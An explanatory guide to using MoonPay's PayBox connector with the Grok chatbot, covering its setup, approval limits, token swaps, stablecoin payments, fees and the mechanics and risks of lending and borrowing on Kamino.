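# Buying and lending cryptocurrency through Grok with MoonPay's PayBox

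## What was launched in August 2026, and who runs each part?

On 31 August 2026 the payments company MoonPay announced that PayBox, its tool for letting AI assistants make payments, works in Grok, the AI chatbot tied to the social network X. A user who has connected the two can type "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL", an example from MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026). Grok prepares the transaction, the user approves it with a passkey, and PayBox signs it. A passkey is a login credential that stays on the user's device and is unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Users can also set limits within which Grok doesn't need approval for each transaction.

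Users can buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money, move it from one blockchain to another, and book flights through the same connection. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* that they can also use it to earn a return by lending a dollar-linked token through Kamino, a lending service on the Solana blockchain.

### Blockchains, wallets and agents

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what. A network of independent computers keeps copies of it in agreement, with no bank or other central operator in charge. Solana and Ethereum are two of the best known. Each has its own token (Solana's is SOL), and anyone can issue further tokens on top. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold its price at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Examples include USDC, from the company Circle, and PYUSD, which carries PayPal's brand. Someone who turns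 $100 into PYUSD expects to have about $100 next week, but if they then swap it for SOL, the value of their holding will change every minute.

Each holding on the ledger sits at an address, and anyone with the matching private key, a secret number, can authorise a transfer out of it. They do this with a digital signature, which only that key can produce but anyone can check. A wallet is software that manages keys and produces signatures, while the tokens themselves stay on the ledger. A cryptocurrency exchange usually holds the keys, and its customers have a claim on the exchange. With a self-custodial wallet, the user controls the keys and no company holds the assets. MoonPay describes PayBox wallets as self-custodial, with each key split so that neither MoonPay nor the AI can sign alone.

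An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions as well as write answers. Grok gets these tools through connectors, which are links to outside services. PayBox's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links. The outside service runs a server that publishes a list of functions, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and Grok loads this list. When a user's request matches a function, Grok fills in the inputs, which for the swap above would include the two tokens and the amount, and sends the call to the server. The server carries it out and returns a result. Grok only turns the user's request into a structured call and never handles a key.

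### Who does what

The company that runs Grok has changed its name twice, which makes the coverage confusing. It began as xAI. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX then bought it, which put Grok and X under the same owner as the Starlink satellite internet service, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*. In August 2026 it operated as SpaceXAI. It is now called SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, the name used in Real Python's *Grok* and on the company's own help pages.

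MoonPay runs PayBox, using key-management technology from Sodot, a firm it acquired earlier in 2026. PayBox users contract with Launchpad Limited, a British Virgin Islands company in the MoonPay group. Users don't need a MoonPay account because PayBox has its own sign-up.

Outside parties handle the steps after PayBox. The computers that run Solana, Ethereum or another network check each signature and update the ledger. Programs that other developers wrote run on those networks and provide the service. A trading program finds the SOL that the user wants, and Kamino takes the deposit or makes the loan.

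To make a swap, Grok sends a request to PayBox. PayBox confirms that the request comes from the AI client the user set up and checks it against that client's grant, the permissions and limits the user has given it. If the grant allows the swap automatically, PayBox carries it out and logs it. Otherwise, PayBox holds the request and notifies the user. Once the user approves it with a passkey, PayBox executes exactly the operation approved. MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox* describes this sequence and adds that funds go straight from the user's wallet or card to the recipient, never through PayBox.

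No single company is responsible for the whole process, from interpreting the user's request to settling the transaction. SpaceXSI supplies the model that interprets the request but plays no part in signing the transaction. PayBox can enforce a limit on amount or network, but it cannot detect whether Grok misunderstood a request that falls within those limits. The blockchain checks only that the signature is valid.

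### How a user connects the two

MoonPay sets out seven steps:

1. Open the connectors page on Grok's website.
2. Select New Connector.
3. Choose Custom.
4. Enter PayBox as the name.
5. Paste the address of PayBox's server into the Server URL field.
6. Select Add Connector.
7. Sign in to PayBox and complete the authorisation.

The last step uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person log in at one service and give another limited access without sharing a password. The name in step 4 is only a label. The address in step 5 determines where Grok sends its requests, so it is the line to copy with care.

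The steps also assume that the user has already set up PayBox. MoonPay (2026) described that process when it first launched PayBox, for the assistants Claude and ChatGPT. Users create an account, register a passkey, create or import a wallet, and add payment cards if they want. They can add money from an existing wallet, or from a card after a one-time identity check.

PayBox came to Grok as a custom connector, as the word "Custom" in step 3 indicates. SpaceXSI's *Connectors* describes three kinds of connector. SpaceXSI builds and maintains a few itself, for services such as Gmail and Salesforce. It also keeps a catalogue of ready-made links to other companies' products, including GitHub, Notion and Canva. For services missing from the catalogue, users can add a custom connector to any MCP server that Grok can reach over the public internet. SpaceXSI does not name PayBox among its built-in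 connectors or its "notable" catalogue entries, though the full catalogue is longer than the list it prints.

PayBox in Grok is an add-on that each user installs. Without it, Grok has no button for buying cryptocurrency. The published steps don't require SpaceXSI to review or approve the server, but on Grok's business plans an administrator has to set up a connector before staff can use it. Grok has accepted outside servers of this kind since 6 May 2026, when the company announced "Bring Your Own MCP" in xAI's *Connectors in web, iOS, and Android* (2026). The announcement gave internal knowledge bases and private company software as examples and did not mention payments.

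The installation steps suggest that MoonPay made its product work with a connection feature Grok already offered to everyone. MoonPay's announcement contains no statement from SpaceXAI or X, and Grigera Naón quotes only MoonPay. SpaceXAI may have welcomed the launch elsewhere, but the product does not depend on its approval. The *Fortune* article can give the impression that the launch was X's decision, because its headline describes X's AI tool as "now" allowing users to buy or lend crypto, and the article connects the launch to Musk's history as a cofounder of PayPal.

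### From February to August 2026

MoonPay had spent the year building towards this. In February it released MoonAgents, software that gives AI agents access to wallets and funds through typed commands, so in practice it was for developers. A desktop version followed on 3 June. It let people fund wallets, trade and schedule automated strategies by writing ordinary prompts (MoonPay, 2026), but they still had to download a separate program to run alongside the AI.

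PayBox brought the same idea into the chat window. MoonPay showed it to the press on 23 July (Roberts, 2026, *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT*) and opened it to Claude and ChatGPT users on 29 July. They connected it through a custom connector, as Grok users later would. More AI platforms were due within about a month, according to The Block's *MoonPay launches PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude*, and MoonPay roughly kept to that schedule.

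In the last days of August, MoonPay added loans and deposits through Kamino for ChatGPT and Claude users outside the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. On 31 August, Grok became the third assistant to work with PayBox, The Paypers noted. *Fortune* described the Grok service as available globally, which fits PayBox as a whole, but the lending feature had launched days earlier with those four places excluded.

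Other payment companies were competing for the same customers. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for AI agents to make purchases in April 2025. Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, followed in May 2025 with x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins. PayBox uses x402 for payments to online services and Visa's system for card payments.

### Grok Bot is a different product

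SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August, 20 days before the PayBox announcement. Despite the similar name, Grok and Grok Bot are "two different apps", according to SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, and Grok Bot uses a different account to sign in, one from Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. Grok Bot is a set of AI agents that work on their own cloud computer, with a browser, files and a command line, and keep running after the user closes the laptop. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) offered it as a beta to subscribers on three of the more expensive plans. By November it was available on more plans and on Windows, Linux and Android.

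The confusion matters because Grok Bot can also spend money, but without PayBox, MoonPay or a crypto key. At a checkout, it can use a card the user has saved in its Vault, a card the user types into a secure form, or a connected wallet. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* lists Link, X Money and Shop Pay as wallets. Link belongs to the payments company Stripe, which also promotes a version of it for AI agents in *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

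The safeguards differ too. A card in Grok Bot's Vault fills in at checkout without separate approval for each purchase, and the model can see the card's number and security code in chats in the Grok Bot app, as SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains. MoonPay claims that the AI never sees card details with PayBox. A news story about "Grok" buying things could refer to either arrangement, and what protects the money depends on which one it is.

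Grok Bot should, in principle, also be able to use PayBox. Its desktop app has a form for adding a custom connector, where the user enters a name and a server address much as in Grok. SpaceXSI had documented that form by 12 November. MoonPay describes PayBox as open to any agent that can hold an access key and make secure web requests. But MoonPay's seven steps lead to the chatbot's connectors page, and SpaceXSI does not mention PayBox in its Grok Bot instructions.

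A user who wants PayBox in both apps should probably expect to install it twice. Joshi (2026), in *How to Add MCP Servers to Grok Bot*, a guide from the connector firm Composio, says that the set-up for one does not carry over to the other. Joshi also wrote, on 3 September, that Grok Bot had no place to paste a server address and that users had to ask the Bot in chat, but the November form has made that part out of date. Nowledge, another software vendor, implies the opposite about set-up in *Grok Bot*, which tells users to check that their connector exists on Grok's own connectors page and then enable it in the Bot's settings. SpaceXSI ties app connections to the account the user signs in to Grok Bot with, which favours Joshi's view.

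Adding PayBox to Grok Bot exposes the wallet more than adding it to the chatbot, because a connected app is available to every Bot on the account. A Bot set up to sort email could reach the wallet connection too. MoonPay instead advises using a separate client for each agent, so that the log stays readable and the user can cut off one agent without cutting off the rest. A Bot can also run a scheduled job overnight, whereas someone chatting with Grok is normally at the keyboard when it prepares a transaction. If every transaction needs a passkey, no money moves until the user provides it, and the job may lapse before then. According to SpaceXSI, Grok Bot's own approval requests expire after 30 minutes when they come from scheduled work, and the user then has to ask the Bot to try again. If the user has let PayBox act within limits, the money can move while the user is asleep.

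## What can a user buy, swap or pay for through Grok?

With PayBox connected, a user can ask Grok to buy tokens with ordinary money, swap one token for another, move value to a different blockchain, send tokens to someone else, or pay an online service in stablecoins. MoonPay's example prompts are only a few words long, but they can lead to very different blockchain transactions and costs.

### Buying, swapping and moving tokens

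With an onramp, the user pays MoonPay by card or another ordinary method, and MoonPay then sends tokens from an address it controls to the user's address. The blockchain records only the token transfer, in the same way as any other transfer. Card buyers must first pass MoonPay's one-time identity check. Selling crypto for ordinary money requires a licence in most countries.

A swap takes place on a single blockchain. Many swaps run through a pool, a program that holds two tokens and lets anyone trade one for the other. When a user swaps PYUSD for SOL, the PYUSD goes into the pool and SOL comes out, in one transaction that either completes in full or fails. The pool calculates the price from how much of each token it holds. Each purchase of SOL therefore raises the price for the next buyer, and a large order in a small pool gets a poor rate.

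A service called Jupiter searches many Solana pools for the best price. Solana named it as one of five projects in a November update to PayBox, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Names Five Projects in MoonPay PayBox Plugin Update* (2026). MoonPay did not say which trading venue handles the swaps it announced for Grok in August.

The price can move between Grok's quote and the swap because other people's trades may reach the pool first. Traders call this slippage. A swap transaction normally includes a minimum amount that the user will accept. If the pool can't deliver that much, the swap fails and the user keeps the original tokens but usually still pays the network fee. MoonPay's help page *PayBox* lists what users see before they approve a wallet operation, including the chain, contract, function and value. The list does not include the expected rate or the minimum, so a user who cares about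 the price may want to ask Grok for them before approving.

A user needs a bridge when they have tokens on one blockchain and want them on another. Tokens can't leave their blockchain, so one common kind of bridge destroys or locks them on the first chain, waits for confirmation, and then issues the same amount on the second. Circle runs a bridge for USDC that destroys and reissues tokens. The user depends on the bridge working correctly at both ends and may have to wait in between. MoonPay gives "bridge funds to Robinhood Chain" as an example prompt, but doesn't say which bridge PayBox uses or what it charges.

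The simplest of these operations is a transfer, which sends a specified amount to an address and can't be reversed. MoonPay advertises that PayBox saves people from copying addresses between browser tabs, but the address must still be correct, and the approval screen is the user's last chance to check it.

### Which networks work?

In July MoonPay listed eight networks for PayBox and said more would follow: Solana, Ethereum, Hyperliquid, Tempo, Base, Robinhood Chain, Arbitrum and Polygon. All except Solana can run programs written for Ethereum, which makes it fairly easy for a wallet to support them together. Bitcoin's network was not on the list. The MoonPay platform that Grigera Naón mentions, which covers more than 200 blockchains, is a separate product for businesses and institutions.

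The network matters even when a token has the same name on each one. PYUSD exists on both Ethereum and Solana, and a balance on one can't be used for a payment on the other. MoonPay's prompt "onramp $100 into PYUSD" does not specify a network. If the PYUSD arrives on Ethereum, the user has to bridge it to Solana before swapping it for SOL there, which adds a fee and a delay. Naming the network in the prompt, as in "onramp $100 into PYUSD on Solana", is safer.

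### What happens to $100

MoonPay's announcements and help pages for PayBox don't list fees, so any estimate has to be based on its other products. In August 2025, MoonPay's *What is the breakdown of fees per transaction?* listed a processing fee of 1% to 4.5%, depending on the transaction and payment method, plus a variable network fee and any fee set by a partner company. According to the page, the network fee applies to orders for bitcoin, ether and tokens on Ethereum, so an order for PYUSD on Solana might not incur it.

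PayBox could be cheaper. MoonPay advertises stablecoin onramps with no fee on *MoonAgents*, the page for its earlier agent software, and swaps with no processing fee in its consumer app. It has not said that either offer extends to PayBox.

The price of a token can also include a spread, which is the difference between what the seller pays for the token and what it charges. MoonPay's *Pricing Disclosure* for Europe states that the displayed price includes all spreads and is the price the customer will pay. MoonPay shows the network fee there as a separate line and warns that a bank or card provider may add its own charges.

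The table shows what happens to $100 under each of MoonPay's two example prompts. The 1% and 4.5% fees are the lowest and highest in the published range, and the zero-fee column shows the result if PayBox matches the MoonAgents offer. EconoTimes reported the SOL price of $72.34 for the morning of 17 November. The other inputs are assumptions: MoonPay takes its fee out of the $100, PYUSD costs exactly $1, the trading venue charges nothing, and slippage is 0.5%.

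| | No fee | 1% fee | 4.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| MoonPay's fee | $0.00 | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| PYUSD received | 100.00 | 99.00 | 95.50 |
| SOL quoted | 1.382 | 1.369 | 1.320 |
| SOL received after slippage | 1.375 | 1.362 | 1.314 |
| Value at the quoted price | $99.50 | $98.51 | $95.02 |

On these numbers, the onramp fee adds far more to the cost than slippage does. Solana's network fee hardly matters, because an assumed fee of 0.0001 SOL would cost less than one cent. Ethereum's network fee can be much higher when the network is busy, and could then take a noticeable share of a $100 trade.

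If MoonPay takes a fee out of the first $100, the wallet will hold less than 100 PYUSD, and the user can't then carry out the second prompt, "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL". Grok would have to reduce the amount or ask the user what to do.

A new user may also lack the token needed to pay network fees. Networks collect these fees in their own token, so a swap on Solana normally requires some SOL. MoonPay advises users whose requests fail to check that they hold a small amount of SOL, separate from whatever they are swapping. Someone whose new wallet contains only PYUSD may therefore be unable to swap it for SOL unless PayBox or the trading venue covers the fee. MoonPay sells SOL directly for ordinary money in its consumer app. If the same purchase works through PayBox, a user who wants SOL could skip PYUSD and avoid both the fee problem and the cost of the swap.

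### Can users add a payment card?

MoonPay has contradicted itself about payment cards. It said in its July launch announcement that users could add them, and The Block repeated this. In the August announcement for Grok, MoonPay again listed cards among the things PayBox connects to the assistant.

On the day of the July launch, however, MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* said that card support was "coming in Phase 2". On 27 November, MoonPay's main help page still described cards as "coming in a future release" and said that only wallets and secrets (such as passwords and access keys for other services) were available at that time.

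The support pages are probably right. They are written for people setting up the product, were consistent from launch day to late November, and include the most recent statement on the matter. The announcements seem to have described the planned product as if it were already complete. The support pages do explain how card payments will work, with one-time virtual cards restricted by merchant and amount, but Grok users apparently can't make these payments yet.

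People may still be able to buy crypto with a card even if they can't store one in PayBox. A stored card would let Grok spend from it at a shop. To fund a wallet by card, the user buys crypto from MoonPay and can enter the card details at MoonPay's checkout. In July, MoonPay described card funding as a separate step, and nothing on the help page withdraws that option. Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, instead reported that users could fund the wallet from a bank account or with cryptocurrency.

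Sending tokens from an existing wallet is the only funding method that doesn't depend on any of this. A user without crypto should check which payment methods MoonPay offers in their country before relying on the onramp. Until stored cards arrive, Grok can pay for things like flights only with the user's tokens, so the user has to fund the wallet first.

### Flights, restaurants and shopping

PayBox pays online services through Coinbase's x402 standard, named after "402 Payment Required", a rarely used response code in the web's basic protocol. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software projects, now governs the standard. The Block reports that more than 20 organisations back it, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Amazon's cloud business.

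Fireblocks' *x402 agent*, a guide to payment software from a company that provides crypto wallets to businesses, covers the exchange between the buyer's software and the seller. In outline, a payment goes like this:

1. The agent's software asks an online service for something, such as a booking.
2. The service replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The wallet signs a payment for that amount in a stablecoin.
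4. The software repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The service, or a company working for it, checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.
6. The service delivers what the user bought.

A company called a facilitator submits the payment and pays the network fee, so the user needs stablecoins but, unlike in an ordinary swap, no SOL or ether. The basic x402 payment adds no fee, and the seller receives the full amount, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). A seller can still charge more for its service, and some payment companies deduct a fee from what sellers receive.

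The first services that PayBox could pay were AgentRes.dev for restaurant reservations, Purch.xyz for shopping and BRIJ.fi for flights. MoonPay used "book my flight" as an example for Grok, and Grigera Naón mentions restaurant reservations through Grok. Neither mentions shopping through Grok specifically, though MoonPay lists no restrictions specific to Grok.

Roberts described the range as running from Resy, a restaurant booking service, to Amazon, but added that a merchant must have set itself up to deal with agents. A service such as Purch.xyz presumably takes the user's stablecoins and places the order with the retailer, which would let people buy from shops that don't support x402. If an order went wrong, buyers would depend on the intermediary as well as the shop.

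### Which promised functions have arrived?

In July MoonPay promised to extend PayBox to routing swaps, trading perpetual futures and managing liquidity. Neeraj Prasad, chief engineer of MoonPay Labs, told The Block to expect all three within a month. MoonPay was already presenting "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" as something users could do, so by routing swaps Prasad may have meant access to more trading venues.

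MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) announced lending on 27 August. On 8 September the company added Sunrise, a service for trading tokens on Solana, and this time it included Grok. Users can tell the assistant to buy or sell a supported token, or to trade it only if it reaches a target price. MoonPay does not guarantee that an order will go through.

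The headline of MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Sunrise, Bringing Staking, Swapping, and Liquidity Access* (2026) suggests more than its text supports. Staking means locking up tokens to help run a network in return for rewards, and the announcement gives no instruction for it. "Liquidity" in the announcement refers to Sunrise making sure new tokens have enough supply on the market for people to trade them. Managing liquidity normally means putting one's own tokens into a pool to earn a share of the trading fees, which MoonPay does not describe.

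Perpetual futures are contracts that let people bet on a token's price with no expiry date, often with several times the money they put in. PayBox may have gained them in the November update, because Jupiter, one of the five projects that Solana named, offers them as well as swaps. The others were Sunrise, Kamino, the trading venue Phoenix and Collector Crypt, a marketplace for collectible cards. EconoTimes listed the projects but didn't report which of their functions PayBox supports or whether those functions work in Grok. Nearly four months after Prasad gave his one-month estimate, perpetual futures and liquidity management remained unconfirmed for Grok users.

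### How much do people use it?

MoonPay does not appear to have published how many people use PayBox or how many transactions they make, through Grok or any other assistant. It advertises that Sodot's technology secures more than 10 million wallets and $50 billion in assets. Those belong to customers of other crypto companies that use the technology, so the figures don't measure demand for PayBox.

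Figures for x402 are easier to find but can mislead. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 18.3 million x402-type payments on five networks in August 2026, worth $2.59 billion. A single contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of that value. The remaining $317 million still includes deposits at a trading venue and other uses unrelated to AI, because this kind of signed payment predates x402 and anyone can use it.

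Bitquery attributed 71% of the payments to agents, software that pays without a person approving each purchase. Most were for a cent or less. One wallet on Base had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, and a group of addresses on Polygon had passed one-cent payments among themselves about 5.7 million times. Excluding those two patterns, Bitquery estimated genuine agent commerce at about 2.2 million payments a month.

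Bitquery's estimate that agents on Base and Polygon moved a combined $57,000 or so in August looks too low, because its breakdown assigns that whole sum to the one-cent payments on Polygon. The busy wallet on Base paid about 0.7 cents each time, or roughly $92,000 over the 52 days. Together, these payments probably totaled more than $100,000 in August, still a tiny part of the $2.59 billion.

Solana, the network featured in most PayBox announcements, is missing from those totals because its payments have no marker identifying them as x402. Bitquery instead sampled one day in August and found about 870,000 payments on Solana of a cent or less in which someone other than the payer covered the network fee. These came through some 15,000 different fee-payers, a much wider spread than on Base or Polygon, although the count may include spam. A flight booked through Grok would cost far more than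 the typical payment in any of this data.

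## How do lending and borrowing through Grok work?

When a user tells an assistant to "lend $500 USDC on Kamino", one of MoonPay's example prompts, PayBox signs a transaction that moves the USDC from the user's wallet into Kamino, a set of lending programs on Solana. PayBox doesn't make loans or pay interest itself. The interest rates, collateral rules and most of the risks are Kamino's. People could already do this on Kamino's website, and Solana Compass, a news site that covers the network, describes the PayBox connection as a text prompt that replaces that website rather than a new loan product.

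Depositors put tokens into Kamino's shared pools. Borrowers take tokens out after posting collateral, which Kamino's program can sell if the loan becomes too risky. In late August 2026, Kamino held about $1.3 billion of users' tokens and had about $1 billion in active loans, according to Solana Compass, citing the data site DeFiLlama. That made it the largest lending protocol on Solana by deposits.

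MoonPay announced both deposits and loans for Claude and ChatGPT, but it's less clear whether Grok users get both. Grigera Naón mentions only earning a return on USDC, Solana Compass (2026) reports that Grok users can also manage loans, and MoonPay's Grok announcement mentions neither. Borrowing probably works in Grok, because all three assistants reach PayBox through a custom connector and MoonPay hasn't described a reduced version for Grok. MoonPay's country restrictions for Claude and ChatGPT users also apply in Grok.

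### What a $500 deposit earns

Kamino keeps a separate pool for each token in each of its markets. A user who deposits USDC receives kUSDC, a token that represents a share of the pool. The user's kUSDC balance stays the same, but each kUSDC can be exchanged for more USDC as borrowers pay interest. According to Kamino, the user withdraws by handing back the kUSDC and gets the deposit plus the interest.

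The return depends on what borrowers pay and on how much of the pool they have borrowed, which Kamino calls utilisation:

utilisation = amount borrowed ÷ amount deposited

If depositors have put in $1,000 and borrowers have taken $700, utilisation is 70%. The remaining $300 earns nothing, but its owners still share in the interest. Kamino also keeps part of the interest, 15% for USDC in its Main Market. The depositor's rate is therefore roughly:

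deposit rate = borrow rate × utilisation × (1 − Kamino's share)

Kamino gives an example in which the borrow rate is 12%, utilisation is 80% and Kamino keeps 15% of the interest. The deposit rate is then 8.16%, so $500 would earn $40.80 in a year. Another Kamino page uses a 5% borrow rate at the same utilisation, which would reduce the year's earnings to $17. Actual rates change as people borrow and repay. Kamino publishes them for each pool through a public data feed, and a user should check the current rate before depositing.

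Rates climb steeply once borrowers have taken most of a pool. In Kamino's 5% example, the borrow rate is 53.3% at 85% utilisation, where depositors earn 38.5%, and it reaches 150% at 95% utilisation. Such rates attract new deposits and push borrowers to repay, so they tend not to last. A $500 deposit earns about 53 cents in a day at 38.5%, but someone who sees that rate in a chat shouldn't expect to earn $193 over the year.

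Kamino charges nothing to deposit or withdraw, according to its *How interest rates work*, but buying USDC with ordinary money can carry a substantial fee. If MoonPay charged PayBox users 4.5%, the top of the range it has published for its other products, it would take $22.50 out of $500. The remaining $477.50 would need about seven months to earn that back at 8.16% a year, and nearly 17 months at 3.4%.

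The prompt "lend $500 USDC on Kamino" also doesn't specify which market to use. Kamino has four, and the same token earns different rates in each because the borrowers and their collateral differ. The Main Market accepts Solana's most widely used tokens, while the Altcoins Market accepts more volatile ones, and Kamino keeps 20% of the interest on USDC there. A user who asks for the best rate could end up lending against the riskiest collateral.

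Kamino also has fixed-rate pools, where depositors who want to withdraw before the term ends have to join a queue. MoonPay doesn't say which markets or pools PayBox uses, so a safer prompt would name the Main Market and a variable rate.

### Borrowing against SOL

People borrow against crypto when they want dollars to spend but don't want to sell their tokens. Kamino doesn't check a borrower's identity or credit history, and acknowledges that it has no legal recourse if someone fails to repay. The collateral is the only security for the loan, so it has to be worth more than the borrower owes.

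Kamino measures this with the loan-to-value ratio, or LTV:

LTV = value of the debt ÷ value of the collateral

Each loan has a maximum loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which determines how much the user can borrow, and a higher liquidation LTV. Once the loan passes the liquidation LTV, outsiders can start selling the collateral. Kamino gives 75% and 80% as example limits for SOL. The live settings may differ, which would change the results of the calculations below.

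Suppose a user posts 10 SOL when SOL costs $80 and borrows 400 USDC. The collateral is worth $800 and the LTV is 50%. The SOL price at which liquidation can begin is:

liquidation price = debt ÷ (number of SOL × liquidation LTV) = $400 ÷ (10 × 0.80) = $50

SOL would have to fall by 37.5% to reach that level. At the 17 November price of $72.34, the same loan would have had an LTV of 55.3%, and a 31% fall would have been enough.

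The table shows how the size of the loan changes the risk. The last column is for a borrower who repays nothing for a year, while interest adds 10% to the debt.

| USDC borrowed against 10 SOL | LTV at $80 per SOL | Liquidation price | Fall from $80 | Liquidation price after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | $25.00 | 68.75% | $27.50 |
| 400 | 50% | $50.00 | 37.5% | $55.00 |
| 600 | 75% | $75.00 | 6.25% | $82.50 |

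A user who borrows the full $600 can lose collateral even if the price of SOL never moves. At 10% interest, the debt would reach $640, or 80% of the $800 of collateral, after eight months. Kamino's variable rates can jump, and at 40% the same debt would reach $640 in two months.

Borrowing a more volatile token lowers the limit further. Kamino multiplies such debts by a "borrow factor" when it assesses the loan. In its example, the factor is 1 for USDC and 2 for BONK, a memecoin. The $800 of SOL that would support a $600 loan in USDC would therefore support only $300 in BONK.

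A fixed-rate loan keeps the interest rate steady but has an end date. Renewal isn't automatic, because it requires available funds and no depositors waiting to withdraw. If the borrower does nothing, liquidators can liquidate the loan about six hours after it matures, however much collateral backs it. MoonPay's example prompt "borrow against my SOL" doesn't specify the amount or token to borrow or the type of rate, so Grok has to ask about these or choose them itself.

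### What happens in a liquidation

Liquidators are outside traders, usually running automated software. They repay part of a borrower's debt and take collateral worth slightly more in return. Kamino lets them close up to 10% of a position in each round. The extra collateral they receive is the borrower's penalty, which starts at 0.1% and can rise to 10% if the loan stays over its limit.

If SOL fell to $49.90 in the example above, a liquidator could repay $40 of the $400 debt and take $40.04 worth of SOL. The user would then owe $360 against about 9.2 SOL. The LTV would drop to 78.4%, and another round could begin only if SOL fell below about $48.93. With the maximum penalty, the liquidator would take $44 worth of SOL for the same $40. The user can stop further liquidation by repaying some of the debt or adding collateral between rounds.

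The user may lose more from giving up SOL at a low price than from the penalty. The liquidator takes about 0.8 SOL to clear $40 of debt, and if SOL later returned to $80, those tokens would be worth $64.

Kamino's documentation isn't consistent about these terms. Another page gives a starting penalty of 2% and an example in which the liquidator repays 20% of the debt at once. Under those terms, the liquidator would repay $80 and take $81.60 worth of SOL. That page may be out of date, because it uses the name Kamino Lend, while the pages with the 0.1% figure use Kamino Borrow. The maximum penalty is 10% in both versions.

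### What can go wrong for depositors

Liquidation protects depositors only if it happens quickly enough. If SOL dropped straight from above $50 to below $40, selling all 10 SOL in the example wouldn't cover the $400 debt, and the borrower would have little reason to repay it. The shortfall could begin as soon as SOL fell below $44, because a liquidator entitled to a 10% bonus would need $440 worth of SOL to clear the whole debt.

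Kamino calls this bad debt. Clearing it may require what Kamino calls "socialize-loss", which presumably means dividing the loss among the pool's depositors. Morpho, another lending protocol, says that bad debt is a loss for the lenders in the affected market. Kamino separates its markets, so bad loans in the Altcoins Market shouldn't reduce deposits in the Main Market.

Lending programs also rely on outside data feeds for token prices. If the price given for some collateral is too high, a borrower can take out a loan worth more than the collateral and never repay it. If the price is too low, the program can liquidate healthy loans. In April 2025 an attacker took about $5.8 million from Loopscale, another Solana lending protocol, by exploiting how it priced one type of collateral. The attacker returned the money after negotiations.

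A bug in the lending program itself could also let someone drain a pool, which PayBox's security can't prevent. A deposit moves USDC into a pool from which strangers borrow, although MoonPay wrote of the Kamino feature that "funds and keys do not move outside the user's control". The user's wallet then holds kUSDC, a claim on the pool. Splitting the wallet's key only makes that claim harder to steal.

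Even if Kamino works perfectly, depositors get back USDC, whose value depends on Circle. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023, after the failure of a bank that held part of its reserves. A depositor who needed dollars that weekend would have taken a loss. Someone who had borrowed USDC against SOL could have repaid it for less, but borrowers who had posted USDC as collateral would have moved closer to liquidation.

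Depositors may also have to wait for their money. They can withdraw only while the pool has tokens left to pay out, although *How interest rates work* says they can leave "at any time". At 100% utilisation, nobody can withdraw until a borrower repays or someone deposits more. High interest rates normally prevent this, but Kamino accepts that they might not work in a market crash, when borrowers may be unable to repay, or if an attacker borrows everything and pays the interest just to block withdrawals.

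For those cases Kamino has further safeguards, including daily caps and a procedure called auto-deleverage, which gives borrowers a grace period to reduce their debts and then forces the reduction on those who haven't. Even a borrower with plenty of collateral could apparently face this because of trouble in the pool, and would need to hear about it in time to respond.

### Does Grok show the risk or watch the loan?

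Kamino says its website shows borrowers the yearly interest and the effect on their LTV as they set up a loan. MoonPay's list of what PayBox's approval screen displays does not include LTV, liquidation price or interest rate. Someone approving the $600 loan might see only that Grok is requesting to borrow 600 USDC from Kamino, and not that liquidation could begin if SOL's price falls 6.25%.

The user therefore has to get these figures from the conversation. MoonPay doesn't say whether PayBox supplies them to Grok or instructs Grok to show them. Base, the network started by Coinbase, publishes a lending plugin with instructions for the AI to check a loan's "health factor" before and after borrowing and show it to the user. The health factor is usually the liquidation LTV divided by the current LTV, and liquidation can begin when it falls below 1. The 400 USDC loan would start at 1.6. Morpho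 advises developers to make the health factor the most prominent number for anyone with an open loan.

A Grok user can ask for the same information with a more specific prompt: "On Kamino's Main Market, prepare a variable-rate loan of 400 USDC against 10 SOL. Before I approve it, tell me the interest rate, the liquidation LTV and the SOL price at which liquidation starts." The user can check the liquidation price with the formula above. It's also worth asking where Grok got the interest rate and the liquidation LTV, because it could give plausible figures without looking up Kamino's current settings.

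MoonPay doesn't describe any monitoring after the loan opens. PayBox notifies users when an operation needs approval and emails them a record of what their AI clients have done. A fall in the price of SOL involves neither, so a user who borrows and closes the chat may get no warning. A price alert in another app, set well above the liquidation price, would help. For the loan with a $50 threshold, an alert at $60 would leave some time to act.

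Acting through Grok may also take longer than the user expects. If every operation needs approval, a repayment request Grok prepares will time out if the user is asleep or away from their phone. The user also needs USDC to repay with, and may have spent what they borrowed. Kamino can sell part of the collateral to repay the debt in a single transaction, but MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox supports this.

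A loan stays open on Solana and the debt keeps growing after a user cuts off Grok's access, even if they use PayBox's emergency switch to block every AI client. Borrowers should therefore know in advance how to reach their loan without Grok. MoonPay lets users export their wallet's private key, so they should be able to load the wallet into other software and repay on Kamino's website.

### Can Grok users earn interest through Aave?

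Aave is a pooled lending protocol like Kamino, but it runs mainly on Ethereum and compatible networks. When MoonPay launched PayBox for Claude and ChatGPT in July, its example prompts included "Maximize yield using Aave". Crowdfund Insider's *MoonPay Adds Kamino to PayBox, Letting ChatGPT and Claude Manage Solana Lending* also lists Aave among PayBox's original functions.

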